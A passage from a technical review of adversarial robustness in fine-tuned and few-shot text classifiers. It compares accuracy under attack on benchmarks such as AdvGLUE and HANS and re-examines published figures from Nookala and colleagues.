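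The four RoBERTa-based models do rank in the same order on both benchmarks. Four models would do so by chance one time in 24, so this is only weak evidence that in-domain accuracy is a better predictor among versions of a single pretrained model. The averages also hide large differences between tasks. FreeLB raised RoBERTa's adversarial accuracy on RTE from 45% to 62%, but lowered it on matched MNLI from 51% to 32%.

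ELECTRA's low average also comes from only a few tasks. It matches or beats RoBERTa under attack on SST-2, QNLI and QQP, but it scores 23% on RTE, far enough below chance to suggest a systematic error on the entailment tasks. That error has a large effect on the correlation for the eight models.

Fully fine-tuned models lose 34% to 65% of their accuracy on the same benchmark, so a fair comparison with few-shot training has to use the same pretrained model for both methods. Otherwise, differences between models will outweigh differences between methods.

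### Attacking each model separately

Live attacks avoid the surrogate problem. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) ran them against two model families, Pythia and Qwen2.5, in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. They replaced each model's output layer with a classification layer, then fine-tuned the model on 20,000 examples per task. Their main attack appends ten tokens to the text, chosen using the model's own gradients.

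Among the Pythia models, which range from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion weights, the relationship between accuracy and robustness varied by task. On film reviews, the largest model was more accurate than the smallest (95.5% compared with 86.1%), and the attack succeeded less than 20% of the time against the largest but almost every time against the smallest. When the task was to identify the longer of two words, accuracy rose from 87.6% to 96.0%, but the larger models were no more robust. On spam detection, the smallest and largest models were 98% and 99% accurate, yet the attack succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion weights than against one with 124 million.

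In-domain accuracy and robustness can therefore rise together, but a developer who sees higher accuracy on a new task can't assume that robustness has risen too. The result for film reviews may be due more to model size than to accuracy, since the larger models are also more accurate.

### A hundred fine-tuning runs of one model

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only the random starting weights of the classification layer and the order of the training examples. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI's matched development set, and two models agreed on the label for an average of 93.1% of the examples.

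McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence entails any other sentence made from its words. A model that uses it will conclude from "The doctor was paid by the actor" that the doctor paid the actor. HANS also tests for two related shortcuts, which are to assume that a sentence entails any unbroken string of words within it or any complete clause within it. Because HANS has only two labels, chance accuracy is 50%.

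| HANS pairs for which the shortcut gives the wrong answer | Lowest accuracy | Mean | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same words, rearranged (all types) | 5% | 28% | 55% |
| – subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| – sentences with a prepositional phrase | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| – passive sentences | 0% | 1% | 4% |
| Unbroken string of words | 1% | 5% | 14% |
| Complete clause | 3% | 13% | 24% |

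Some of the models could often tell that "The senators mentioned the artist" doesn't imply "The artist mentioned the senators", while others never could. Their MNLI scores fell within a range of 1.2 points, which would have given a developer little basis for choosing among them. The models didn't vary this much on every kind of pair. All of them did badly on passives and on strings of words, and all scored at least 93% in each of the three groups of pairs for which the shortcuts give the right answer.

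The likely explanation is that MNLI contains too few pairs on which the shortcut fails, so quite different rules score nearly the same. The starting weights and the order of the data then determine which rule the model learns. McCoy and colleagues suggest training sets that cover more kinds of sentence as one remedy.

HANS is a narrower test than AdvGLUE. Its sentences follow templates aimed at known weaknesses, and nobody searched for changes that would fool a particular model. AdvGLUE mixes many kinds of attack, so its scores probably vary less from run to run. Still, the standard deviation on the rearranged sentences is 12 points. With that much variation, an average over five runs, as Nookala and colleagues used, would have a standard error of about 5 points, which could easily hide a small difference between two training methods.

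MNLI's stable in-domain scores may also depend on its size. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) repeated fine-tuning with five random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices. The variance in accuracy was 0.07 on QQP and 0.16 on QNLI, both large datasets, but 18.22 on the much smaller RTE. With little training data, in-domain accuracy itself is unstable, which makes it harder to use as a predictor.

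### Training that raises accuracy

If accuracy predicted robustness, training that improves one should tend to improve the other. In *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning*, Turbal, Mazur and colleagues (2025) tested this on three datasets for detecting hate speech, political bias and gender bias. They fine-tuned each model on 600 examples of the target task, either directly or after training it on 12,000 examples from a related task. Then they attacked it with two word-replacement programs, TextFooler and A2T.

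Among the seven fully fine-tuned models, the extra training increased the attack success rate in 18 of 21 comparisons. It did so in 13 of the 15 where in-domain accuracy rose and in 5 of the 6 where accuracy fell, so the direction of the accuracy change barely helped predict the change in robustness. For example, the smaller RoBERTa's accuracy on political bias fell from 68.0% to 67.7%, while the attack success rate rose from 34.8% to 44.5%.

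Qin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains*, looked for the same effect in publicly shared models. They selected ten pairs of classifiers from Hugging Face, a website that hosts open models. In each pair, the second model was fine-tuned from the first. Across six attacks and four sets of reviews, the attack success rate was 12.6 points higher on average against the second model. The rate rose in all eight BERT-type pairs, by an average of 16.8 points, and fell in both ELECTRA pairs.

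This evidence is weaker than it appears. The ten pairs include classifiers for Japanese sentiment, signs of suicidal intent and financial news, but Qin and colleagues attacked them all with English reviews of films and products, so for many of the models the test text was unlike anything in their training data. The experiment also compares robustness before and after fine-tuning without relating it to in-domain accuracy. It shows that further fine-tuning often makes such models easier to fool, but not that higher accuracy is the reason.

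One experiment did find a negative correlation between accuracy and adversarial robustness. *Sibylvariant Transformations for Robust Text Classification* (Harel-Canada, Gulzar and colleagues, 2022) reports a correlation of −0.28 for models that classify the sentiment of reviews. These were BERT models trained on 10 examples per class, expanded thirtyfold with program-generated altered copies, so they were not fully fine-tuned in the sense used here. Harel-Canada and colleagues attacked each model with three programs, using 100 inputs per attack.

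One of their methods for making altered copies raised accuracy on all three sets of reviews, but it also raised the attack success rate in all nine combinations of dataset and attack. On Yelp reviews, for example, accuracy rose from 74.6% to 78.9%, while TextFooler's success rate rose from 48% to 75%. On topic classification, however, several of their methods improved both accuracy and robustness.

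The correlation of −0.28 is weak and accounts for about 8% of the variation. Part of the correlation may arise because success rates aren't adjusted for chance, which makes the weakest models look better than they are. Without the altered copies, the film-review model was only 64.7% accurate.

### Changing robustness while accuracy stays put

Recent defences show most directly how loosely the two quantities are connected. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, add a step called PURE between BERT's last layer and its classification layer. Let X be a matrix with one row for each token in the text, containing the vector that the last layer computes for that token. PURE finds the single direction v that accounts for the most of X and removes it:

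X ← X − (Xv)vᵀ.

It then combines the remaining vectors into one and passes the result to the classification layer. Fine-tuning proceeds as usual, with no adversarial examples. The idea is that attacks exploit a few dominant directions, so removing the largest leaves fewer weak points. These are the results for the smaller BERT on two sets of film reviews, in percent:

| Dataset and training | In-domain | TextFooler | TextBugger | PWWS |
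|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, ordinary | 92.1 | 6.3 | 30.4 | 13.8 |
| SST-2, with PURE | 90.9 | 30.4 | 47.2 | 36.0 |
| MR, ordinary | 85.6 | 5.4 | 24.9 | 13.2 |
| MR, with PURE | 85.6 | 25.9 | 40.1 | 31.6 |

On MR, accuracy under TextFooler rises almost fivefold while in-domain accuracy doesn't change. The paper also tests nine other defences on SST-2. Of the eleven versions of BERT, including the undefended one, ten have an in-domain accuracy between 90.5% and 92.2%, but their accuracy under TextFooler ranges from 4.1% to 30.4%.

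No human checked the attacks, so the accuracies under attack are probably too low throughout. PURE's advantage may also be smaller than it looks. It finds v with a randomised algorithm, which could make the model's scores fluctuate slightly and so disrupt an attack that ranks words by small changes in score. An attack designed against PURE might do better. PURE also did much less for Qwen2.5, a newer kind of model that generates text. Qwen2.5's accuracy under TextFooler rose only from 5.7% to 9.1%, and the other two attacks did about as much damage as without PURE.

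Work on filters for abusive language gives a similar result, with one exception. In *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025), adding adversarial examples to the training data raised adversarial accuracy on the ToxiGen dataset by 45 points for BERT and 59 for RoBERTa, while in-domain accuracy changed by half a point or less. The exception was another dataset, Jigsaw, where the same method lowered in-domain accuracy by 6 points for BERT and 11 for RoBERTa. Switching off two of the network's attention heads, the components that pass information between words, gave about the same adversarial accuracy on Jigsaw and lowered in-domain accuracy by only 0.2 to 0.6 points.

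## How much more do prompt-based few-shot models lose than fully fine-tuned ones?

Prompt-based few-shot models lose slightly more, if they lose more at all. In the 2023 study, the plain prompt-based method lost 36.9% of its in-domain accuracy under attack, and full fine-tuning lost 35.3%. Other reasonable measures reverse that order or widen the gap, and the two figures probably come from different sets of adversarial examples. The comparisons among few-shot methods are more reliable. They include two methods with almost the same in-domain accuracy but very different accuracy under attack, and two with very different in-domain accuracy that perform about equally under attack.

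### Four ways to learn from 64 examples per class

Nookala and colleagues built every model in their main comparison on ALBERT-xxlarge-v2, the largest version of ALBERT. They trained the few-shot models on 64 labelled examples per class and report their results as averages of five runs. Three of the four few-shot methods they tested use prompts.

The method without a prompt is classic few-shot fine-tuning, which uses a new classification layer, as full fine-tuning does.

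LM-BFF, which Gao and colleagues devised, adds a prompt and also demonstrations, which are solved examples placed in the input. It works as follows.

1. The program appends the template to the text, so a film review ends with "It was \_\_\_\_."
2. It picks one training example per class that is close in meaning to the review, fills in the correct label word, and appends that too.
3. Training then works as in other prompt-based fine-tuning.
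4. At test time, the program repeats the prediction with different sets of demonstrations and combines the answers.

With two invented demonstrations, the input for the pizza review would look like this:

*this was probably the best pizza in entire city. It was \_\_\_\_. We loved every dish. It was great. The soup arrived cold. It was terrible.*

Gao and colleagues also have a version that searches for good templates automatically. Nookala and colleagues used handwritten templates, partly because some of the other methods require them.

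Schick and Schütze's Pattern-Exploiting Training (PET) uses several prompts and no demonstrations. Nookala and colleagues trained it with four prompts per task and say they combined the resulting models' predictions. For film reviews, the label words were always "good" and "bad". Two templates came before the review, "It was \_\_\_\_." and "Just \_\_\_\_!", and two came after it, "All in all, it was \_\_\_\_." and "In summary, the movie was \_\_\_\_." The prompts for MNLI and QNLI vary much less, differing only in whether the sentences have quotation marks and whether the label words are "Yes" and "No" or "Right" and "Wrong".

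iPET, the iterative version, also learns from text that nobody has labelled.

1. Nookala and colleagues drew two random sets of 64 labelled examples per class and trained a model on each.
2. Each model then labelled examples from a pool of 500 unlabelled ones. Researchers call such guesses pseudo-labels.
3. The examples that one model had labelled went into the other model's training set, so that neither learned only from its own guesses. The training set was meant to triple in size each time.
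4. They ran three generations of this and tested the final models.

### Accuracy before and under attack

Each cell gives in-domain accuracy and then adversarial accuracy, in percent.

| Training | SST-2 | QQP | MNLI matched | MNLI mismatched | RTE | QNLI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 95.2 → 66.8 | 92.3 → 56.4 | 89.3 → 51.8 | 89.9 → 44.2 | 88.4 → 73.0 | 95.3 → 63.8 | 91.7 → 59.3 |
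| Classic few-shot | 85.6 → 56.2 | 75.0 → 57.2 | 52.3 → 37.7 | 53.5 → 41.6 | 56.9 → 53.3 | 76.8 → 59.6 | 66.2 → 50.9 |
| LM-BFF | 94.0 → 54.1 | 80.1 → 46.2 | 76.7 → 47.1 | 78.3 → 40.1 | 78.1 → 58.8 | 81.4 → 61.5 | 81.4 → 51.3 |
| iPET | 93.4 → 65.9 | 79.4 → 59.6 | 76.1 → 60.3 | 77.3 → 47.2 | 74.2 → 58.1 | 84.6 → 57.4 | 80.8 → 58.1 |
| PET | 93.4 → 61.7 | 73.7 → 59.3 | 74.6 → 55.6 | 75.7 → 44.8 | 72.5 → 54.0 | 81.6 → 67.9 | 78.6 → 57.2 |

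The 66.2 for classic few-shot fine-tuning looks like a slip, since its six scores average 66.7. The difference is too small to matter here.

LM-BFF is 15 points more accurate than classic few-shot fine-tuning in-domain, but only 0.4 points more accurate under attack. The gap under attack is small partly because classic fine-tuning leads by 11 points on QQP. Without QQP, LM-BFF leads by 17 points in-domain and 2.6 under attack. Classic fine-tuning also had less accuracy to lose, since its in-domain average was only 22 points above the 44% that random guessing would average across the six tests.

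On average, iPET is 0.6 points less accurate than LM-BFF in-domain but 6.8 points more accurate under attack. Under attack, it leads by 7 to 13 points on SST-2, QQP and both MNLI tests, and trails by 0.7 on RTE and 4.1 on QNLI. Of the three prompt-based methods, LM-BFF has the highest average accuracy in-domain and the lowest under attack.

SST-2 comes closest to a comparison of models with equal in-domain accuracy, since full fine-tuning and the three prompt-based methods all score between 93.4% and 95.2% on unaltered reviews. Under attack, full fine-tuning keeps 66.8%, iPET 65.9%, PET 61.7% and LM-BFF 54.1%. LM-BFF has the second-highest in-domain score, so a developer could not have predicted its weakness under attack from the in-domain scores.

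In-domain accuracy doesn't help much in choosing between runs of one method either. On QQP, the standard deviation across LM-BFF runs was 0.7 points for in-domain accuracy and 6.4 points for adversarial accuracy. For iPET, the figures were 0.4 and 9.9. McCoy and colleagues found the same pattern in their hundred copies of BERT. Some of the extra variation here must come from the small number of adversarial examples, since each changed answer moves the score further.

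No few-shot method matches full fine-tuning's average accuracy under attack, although iPET comes within 1.2 points. Based on these averages, a developer who has the full dataset and cares only about accuracy under attack has no reason to prefer few-shot training.

### The loss on each task

Nookala and colleagues report these relative drops, in percent. The second row recalculates the drops for full fine-tuning from the accuracies above.

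| Training | SST-2 | QQP (accuracy) | QQP (F1) | MNLI matched | MNLI mismatched | RTE | QNLI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, published | 30.4 | 38.7 | 63.7 | 42.3 | 50.8 | 15.7 | 32.2 | 35.3 |
| Full fine-tuning, recalculated | 29.8 | 38.9 | 63.8 | 42.0 | 50.8 | 17.4 | 33.1 | 35.3 |
| Classic few-shot | 34.3 | 23.7 | 22.5 | 27.9 | 22.2 | 6.3 | 22.4 | 23.1 |
| LM-BFF | 42.4 | 42.3 | 39.0 | 38.6 | 48.8 | 24.7 | 24.4 | 36.9 |
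| iPET | 29.4 | 24.9 | 20.2 | 20.8 | 38.9 | 21.7 | 32.1 | 28.1 |
| PET | 33.9 | 19.5 | 18.9 | 24.6 | 40.8 | 25.5 | 16.8 | 27.2 |

The published drops for full fine-tuning don't quite match the published accuracies. They would match if someone had compared ALBERT's adversarial scores with the in-domain scores of a different model, the large RoBERTa. On RTE, for example, Wang and colleagues give RoBERTa an in-domain accuracy of 86.6%, which produces the published drop of 15.7% ((86.6 − 73.0) / 86.6). ALBERT's own in-domain accuracy of 88.4% produces a drop of 17.4%. The discrepancy doesn't change which method loses more on any task, and the average of 35.3% is correct.

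The paper's text also doesn't match its table in two places. According to the text, LM-BFF is less robust than full fine-tuning on four of the six tasks, but in the table it loses more accuracy on only three (SST-2, QQP and RTE). Full fine-tuning loses more on QNLI and both MNLI tests. The text also reports that classic few-shot fine-tuning loses less than LM-BFF on five tasks, but in the table it loses less on all six. The text is correct that iPET loses less than full fine-tuning on five tasks and that PET does on four, although iPET's advantage on QNLI is only 0.1 points in the published figures.

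The paper's opening figure illustrates the result with SST-2 alone, where LM-BFF lost 42.4% and full fine-tuning lost 30.4%. Of the six gaps, this one is the least favourable to LM-BFF, so the figure makes the difference look much larger than it is on average.

### QQP decides the headline

If QQP is scored by F1 instead of accuracy, full fine-tuning loses more than LM-BFF on that task (64% compared with 39%), and LM-BFF loses more on only two tasks. Full fine-tuning then also has the larger average loss, because its average rises to 39.4% while LM-BFF's falls slightly to 36.4%.

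The two measures disagree so sharply because they treat the label "equivalent" differently. Let t be the number of equivalent pairs that a model finds and w the number of pairs it labels wrongly. Then

F1 = 2t / (2t + w).

The fully fine-tuned ALBERT's errors on AdvGLUE's QQP test set can be worked out from its accuracy and F1. The set has 422 pairs, of which 125 are equivalent. An accuracy of 56.4% means that the model got 184 pairs wrong, and an F1 of 32.35% then means that it correctly identified 44 of the equivalent pairs. It therefore missed 81 equivalent pairs and wrongly labeled 103 others as equivalent. Of the 147 pairs it labeled equivalent, only about 30% were.

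But 30% of the pairs in the test set are equivalent, so picking 147 pairs at random would have found equivalent ones just as often. The model's accuracy of 56.4% looks better than guessing only because most pairs are not equivalent and it gave that answer more often. LM-BFF's 46.2% is below chance. Neither method kept any useful ability on this task, and the difference between their drops mostly reflects their starting accuracies and how often each answers "equivalent".

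Leaving QQP out of this comparison is therefore reasonable. On the other five tests, LM-BFF loses 36.0% and full fine-tuning loses 34.6%, close to the published result.

### Three measures, three orders

Of the three measures below, Nookala and colleagues report only the relative drop. The other two are calculated from their accuracies. The chance-corrected drop is the mean over the six tests.

| Training | Absolute drop (points) | Relative drop | Chance-corrected drop |
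|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 32.4 | 35.3% | 67.5% |
| Classic few-shot | 15.3 | 23.1% | 67.7% |
| LM-BFF | 30.1 | 36.9% | 81.4% |
| iPET | 22.7 | 28.1% | 63.5% |
| PET | 21.4 | 27.2% | 63.1% |

LM-BFF loses 2.3 fewer points than full fine-tuning, but it loses a slightly larger share of its accuracy and a much larger share of its advantage over guessing. The measures disagree because LM-BFF starts 10 points lower. That difference matters more once chance is subtracted, since full fine-tuning starts an average of 47 points above guessing and LM-BFF starts 37 points above it. LM-BFF does worse than full fine-tuning on two tests by absolute drop, three by relative drop and five by chance-corrected drop.

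Classic few-shot fine-tuning changes rank the most: it looks the most robust by relative drop, losing only 23%, but is no better than full fine-tuning once chance accuracy is subtracted. On RTE, for example, the classic model scored 56.9% in-domain, only 4 points above always guessing the most common label, and 53.3% under attack. Its relative drop there, 6.3%, is the smallest in the study because the model had barely learned the task.

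Correcting for chance also weakens the evidence that iPET and PET are more robust than full fine-tuning. Nookala and colleagues conclude that unlabelled data and multiple prompts make prompt-based training more robust than full fine-tuning, rather than less. The two methods have an advantage of 7 to 8 points by relative drop, but only about 4 points by chance-corrected drop. Without QQP, the chance-corrected advantage is about 1 point, which is too small to be meaningful. LM-BFF is still clearly the worst without QQP, with a chance-corrected drop of 75% compared with 64% for full fine-tuning.

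The chance-corrected drop is probably the fairest of the three measures here, because the starting accuracies differ so much and many of the adversarial scores are close to chance. By that measure, plain prompting lost more than full fine-tuning, while iPET and PET lost about as much as full fine-tuning.

### A larger loss is not a less predictable one

Nookala and colleagues conclude that in-domain accuracy predicts adversarial accuracy less well for LM-BFF than for fully fine-tuned models, because LM-BFF's relative drop is larger. This makes sense for a developer who expects the two accuracies to be equal. But if LM-BFF lost exactly 37% of its in-domain accuracy on every task, its in-domain accuracy would predict its adversarial accuracy perfectly.

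A developer who already expects some loss needs to know how much it varies. Using the recalculated figures, full fine-tuning loses between 17% and 51% across tasks, and LM-BFF between 24% and 49%. The standard deviations across the six tests are 11 and 10 points, respectively, so using the average loss to predict the loss on a new task would be about equally inaccurate for either method. The study therefore gives no sign that plain prompt-based training makes adversarial accuracy harder to predict, even where it lowers that accuracy. However, six tests, two of which share a training set, are too few to detect anything but a large difference in variability.

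### Probably not the same test examples

A more basic problem with the comparison to full fine-tuning is that Nookala and colleagues probably copied the fully fine-tuned scores from the AdvGLUE paper. All fourteen scores in the two full fine-tuning rows, counting both accuracy and F1 on QQP, match those Wang and colleagues published for ALBERT, apart from rounding. They also lack standard deviations, which every few-shot score has, and Nookala and colleagues' 2023 paper gives no training settings for full fine-tuning.

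Copying a published baseline is common, but it means that a different team trained the fully fine-tuned models with its own settings, and that those models' adversarial scores come from AdvGLUE's test set. A caption in the 2023 paper refers to that test set for all methods, but the AdvGLUE team kept it hidden until January 2024, six months after the paper appeared at a conference.

The few-shot scores probably come from AdvGLUE's public development set of 738 examples. In the checklist attached to the conference version, Nookala and colleagues say they used standard data splits "publicly available for download". In 2023, the public could download AdvGLUE's development set but not its test set.

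The scores also suggest that the models were tested on the development set. The RTE part of that set has 81 examples, so five runs produce 405 answers, and the average accuracy has to be a whole number divided by 405. It can be 58.5% (237 correct), 58.8% (238) or 59.0% (239), but not 58.6%, 58.7% or 58.9%. LM-BFF's published score is 58.8%. Applying the same check to the other tasks, with the sizes of the two MNLI parts (121 and 162 examples) taken from the copy of the data on Hugging Face, shows that all twelve adversarial accuracies for LM-BFF and classic few-shot fine-tuning are possible scores on the development set. If the scores were unrelated to that set, the chance of all twelve passing would be less than 1 in 500.

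This is still an inference from published numbers, not confirmed by the team's code. The same method can't rule out the test set, which is large enough that almost any score is possible.

In the same check, most of PET's scores don't fit an average of five runs on the development set, but all six fit an average of four. Five of iPET's six scores fit an average of two runs, and the sixth is off by 0.1 points. Nookala and colleagues used four prompts for PET and drew two labelled sets for iPET. PET's scores might therefore be averages over four models with one prompt each, rather than scores for the four models voting together. If so, they don't measure the benefit of combining prompts.

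### How much uncertainty this adds

If the few-shot scores do come from the development set, the gap of 1.6 points between LM-BFF and full fine-tuning is well within sampling error. Each of the six parts of that set contains 78 to 162 examples. If the examples were independent, LM-BFF's average adversarial accuracy would have a margin of error of nearly 4 points, so its relative drop could be from about 32% to 42%. The true margin is probably wider, because the examples aren't fully independent.

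Wang and colleagues created the development and test splits in the same way and divided them at random, so there's no clear reason to expect either to be harder, except on QQP. The two QQP splits have different balances of labels, which affects F1 in particular. A program that always answered "equivalent" would get an F1 of 58% on the development split and 46% on the test split, so part of the few-shot models' better F1 may come from the choice of split.

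AdvGLUE selected its examples by testing them against fully fine-tuned models, which may also favour the few-shot models. If so, LM-BFF's failure to do better than full fine-tuning would be more striking, and the advantage of iPET and PET would be less striking.

Comparisons among the few-shot methods avoid most of these difficulties, because the methods start from the same pretrained model and are apparently tested on the same adversarial examples. iPET's lead of 6.8 points over LM-BFF under attack is probably real, though less certain if it rests on two runs. LM-BFF and classic fine-tuning nearly tie under attack, with a margin of error of several points, but even a true difference of 5 points would be only a third of their in-domain difference.

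### What separates the methods besides the prompt

LM-BFF's poor result is hard to explain because the method differed from PET in several ways. Nookala and colleagues trained LM-BFF for 1,000 steps and PET for 250. With eight examples per step and 128 training examples, as in a two-label task, LM-BFF went through its data about 62 times and PET about 16 times. LM-BFF also used a single prompt with demonstrations, while PET used several differently worded prompts without demonstrations. Any of these differences could be responsible for LM-BFF's larger loss. Testing one prompt without demonstrations, for the same number of steps, would have helped to separate their effects.

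iPET had an advantage in labelled data as well. Each of its models trained directly on 64 labelled examples per class, but learned from pseudo-labels produced by a model that had trained on another 64. Up to 128 labelled examples per class therefore influenced the result, twice as many as for LM-BFF. Nookala and colleagues credit the unlabelled text, which shows the model more varied examples, but the additional labels may have contributed.

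They acknowledge that they tested only a few representative methods and did little tuning of the training settings. They used the settings recommended by each method's creators, reasoning that a developer with very few labelled examples has none to spare for tuning. The LM-BFF settings come from Gao and colleagues, who used RoBERTa rather than ALBERT in the experiments reported earlier. Different settings might change both the in-domain and the adversarial scores.

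They also suggest that later work could attack each model directly and then check the results. They argue that a fixed test set allows a fair comparison, but that requires testing every model on the same examples, and the fully fine-tuned and few-shot models here were probably tested on different ones. Now that the test set is public, researchers could fix this by fine-tuning ALBERT on the full datasets several times and scoring all five methods on the same 4,978 examples.

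## Do more examples, larger models or several prompts narrow the loss?

Larger models usually lose less accuracy on AdvGLUE, and the choice of pretrained model matters at least as much as size. More labelled examples narrowed LM-BFF's loss on film reviews but not on sentence pairs. Unlabelled text and several prompts may also help, but the 2023 study didn't test either one separately.

Nookala and colleagues varied the number of examples, model size and the choice of pretrained model one at a time. They used LM-BFF throughout and tested only on SST-2 and matched MNLI. The drops below are calculated from the accuracies they report.

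### More labelled examples

| K | SST-2 accuracy | Relative drop | Chance-corrected drop | MNLI accuracy | Relative drop | Chance-corrected drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 92.6 → 56.5 | 39.0% | 85% | 69.1 → 49.1 | 28.9% | 56% |
| 32 | 93.2 → 55.3 | 40.7% | 88% | 75.2 → 49.9 | 33.6% | 60% |
| 64 | 94.0 → 54.1 | 42.4% | 91% | 76.7 → 47.1 | 38.6% | 68% |
| 128 | 94.2 → 58.8 | 37.6% | 80% | 80.8 → 51.7 | 36.0% | 61% |
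| 256 | 94.7 → 63.1 | 33.4% | 71% | 83.2 → 53.6 | 35.6% | 59% |

Between K = 16 and K = 256, the relative drop falls from 39.0% to 33.4% on SST-2 but rises from 28.9% to 35.6% on MNLI. The paper's claim that the drop shrinks slightly on both tasks as K grows holds only if the comparison starts at K = 64, where both drops peak.

The model trained on 256 examples per class has the highest accuracy under attack on both tasks, so its larger drop on MNLI doesn't mean that the extra examples did harm. The drop is larger because in-domain accuracy rose by 14 points and adversarial accuracy by only 4.5. Nookala and colleagues describe these results as a trade-off between in-domain accuracy and robustness, but adversarial accuracy didn't fall as in-domain accuracy rose.

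On SST-2, in-domain accuracy is almost no guide to how extra examples affect adversarial accuracy. Increasing the number of examples per class from 64 to 256 adds 0.7 points to in-domain accuracy and 9 points to adversarial accuracy. A developer who tracked only in-domain accuracy would probably stop labelling at 64. From 16 to 64 examples, in-domain accuracy rises by 1.4 points while adversarial accuracy falls by 2.4, although that fall is well within the variation between runs.

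### Larger models

ALBERT comes in four sizes. With K fixed at 64, LM-BFF scored as follows.

| ALBERT version | Weights | SST-2 accuracy | Relative drop | MNLI accuracy | Relative drop | Chance-corrected drop on MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| base | 12 million | 85.6 → 34.2 | 60.0% | 52.5 → 32.9 | 37.3% | 102% |
| large | 18 million | 88.0 → 36.4 | 58.6% | 61.2 → 39.5 | 35.5% | 78% |
| xlarge | 60 million | 89.3 → 45.7 | 48.8% | 67.4 → 39.3 | 41.7% | 82% |
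| xxlarge | 235 million | 94.0 → 54.1 | 42.4% | 76.7 → 47.1 | 38.6% | 68% |

On SST-2, the relative drop shrinks with each increase in model size. On MNLI it shows no steady trend, because the smallest model already scores at chance under attack, which limits how far its accuracy can drop. If we subtract chance accuracy, the loss on MNLI also shrinks with size, though not at every step. The paper is therefore roughly right that larger models lose less on both tasks, although the measure it uses doesn't show this on MNLI.

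In-domain accuracy is a fairly good guide to adversarial accuracy here. The four models rank in the same order on both measures for SST-2, and for MNLI the only exception is a near-tie between the two middle sizes.

Model size has a similar effect in full fine-tuning. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Look Within or Look Beyond?*, fine-tuned the base and large versions of RoBERTa and tested them on AdvGLUE. The large version was less than 3 points better in-domain (91.4% versus 88.7%) but almost 19 points better under attack (55.4% versus 36.6%). The relative drop was 59% for the base version and about 40% for the large one.

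Attacks aimed at each model separately give less encouraging results. Turbal and colleagues attacked classifiers they had trained on only 600 examples (about 300 per class). On average, the attacks succeeded 47% of the time against the smaller BERT and 49% against the larger. The figures were 41% for both sizes of RoBERTa, and 44%, 41% and 44% for three sizes of GPT-2, an early OpenAI text generator. The paper says attack success falls with size in BERT and rises in GPT-2, but these averages, calculated from its main results, differ little between sizes.

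The difference may arise because larger models no longer make the surrogates' errors, which AdvGLUE's examples target, but still have weaknesses of their own. This can't fully explain it, because the live attacks of Howe and colleagues succeeded much less often against larger Pythia models on film reviews. In the newer Qwen2.5 family, size seemed to help on film reviews and on judging which of two replies was less harmful, but not on spam.

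### A different pretrained model

Nookala and colleagues also ran LM-BFF on three pretrained models of broadly similar size, again with K = 64.

| Pretrained model | Weights | SST-2 accuracy | Relative drop | MNLI accuracy | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (large) | 334 million | 89.8 → 29.9 | 66.7% | 57.8 → 35.5 | 38.6% |
| RoBERTa (large) | 355 million | 93.5 → 58.8 | 37.1% | 77.5 → 53.5 | 31.0% |
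| ALBERT (xxlarge) | 235 million | 94.4 → 54.1 | 42.7% | 77.5 → 51.6 | 33.4% |

BERT and the 60-million-weight ALBERT have nearly the same in-domain accuracy on SST-2 (89.8% and 89.3%), but under attack BERT scores 29.9% and ALBERT 45.7%. In-domain accuracy predicts robustness much less well across model families than across sizes of ALBERT. Some of BERT's deficit may come from its use as a surrogate in building AdvGLUE, but RoBERTa was also a surrogate and did best.

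The paper suggests that RoBERTa beats ALBERT because it has more weights, but BERT also has more weights than ALBERT and does far worse. The paper also suggests whole-word masking as a reason, which hides all the pieces of a word at once during pretraining. However, RoBERTa's published recipe hides individual tokens, as BERT's does. RoBERTa was pretrained on much more text than BERT, which is a likelier reason for its lead over BERT, although no experiment here tests that.

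RoBERTa's few-shot scores, unlike ALBERT's, can also be compared with full fine-tuning, because Liu and colleagues fully fine-tuned the same large version. Their scores are consistent with AdvGLUE's public development set, which the few-shot scores probably use too.

| RoBERTa (large) | SST-2 accuracy | Relative drop | MNLI accuracy | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 96.4 → 58.7 | 39.2% | 90.2 → 54.5 | 39.5% |
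| LM-BFF, K = 64 | 93.5 → 58.8 | 37.1% | 77.5 → 53.5 | 31.0% |

On MNLI, accuracy with 393,000 labelled examples is 13 points higher in-domain than with 192, but only 1 point higher under attack. On SST-2, LM-BFF and full fine-tuning tie under attack. LM-BFF loses slightly less accuracy than full fine-tuning on both tasks, whereas with ALBERT it lost much more on SST-2. The comparison covers only two tasks, and two teams trained the models with different settings. Still, it suggests that plain prompting's poor result on SST-2 may be specific to ALBERT, or to the full fine-tuning scores used as its baseline.

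### One configuration, two scores

ALBERT-xxlarge with K = 64 has inconsistent scores on MNLI, though they should match because the same setup appears in all three of these experiments. Its adversarial accuracy is 47.1% in the comparisons of K and model size, but 51.6% in the comparison of pretrained models. Its in-domain accuracy differs by only 0.8 points. On SST-2, its adversarial scores are identical.

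The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. If both figures are averages of five separate runs, the published standard deviations imply a standard error of 1.8 points for their difference, so a gap of 4.5 points could arise by chance but would be unusual. The discrepancy could also be a copying error.

Either way, 4.5 points is exactly what LM-BFF gained on MNLI when K rose from 16 to 256. Several conclusions about MNLI depend on which score is right:

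- With 51.6%, the relative drop at K = 64 becomes 33.4%, and the loss then tends to rise with K throughout instead of peaking in the middle.
- The largest ALBERT would have the smallest relative drop of the four sizes, rather than the third smallest.
- RoBERTa's lead over ALBERT under attack is 1.9 points with the higher score and 6.4 points with the lower one.

The higher score would also change the study's main result. LM-BFF's average relative drop would be 36.2% instead of 36.9%, which would cut the gap to full fine-tuning from 1.6 points to 0.9. The trends on SST-2 are larger and don't depend on the disputed score.

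### More examples can teach a shortcut

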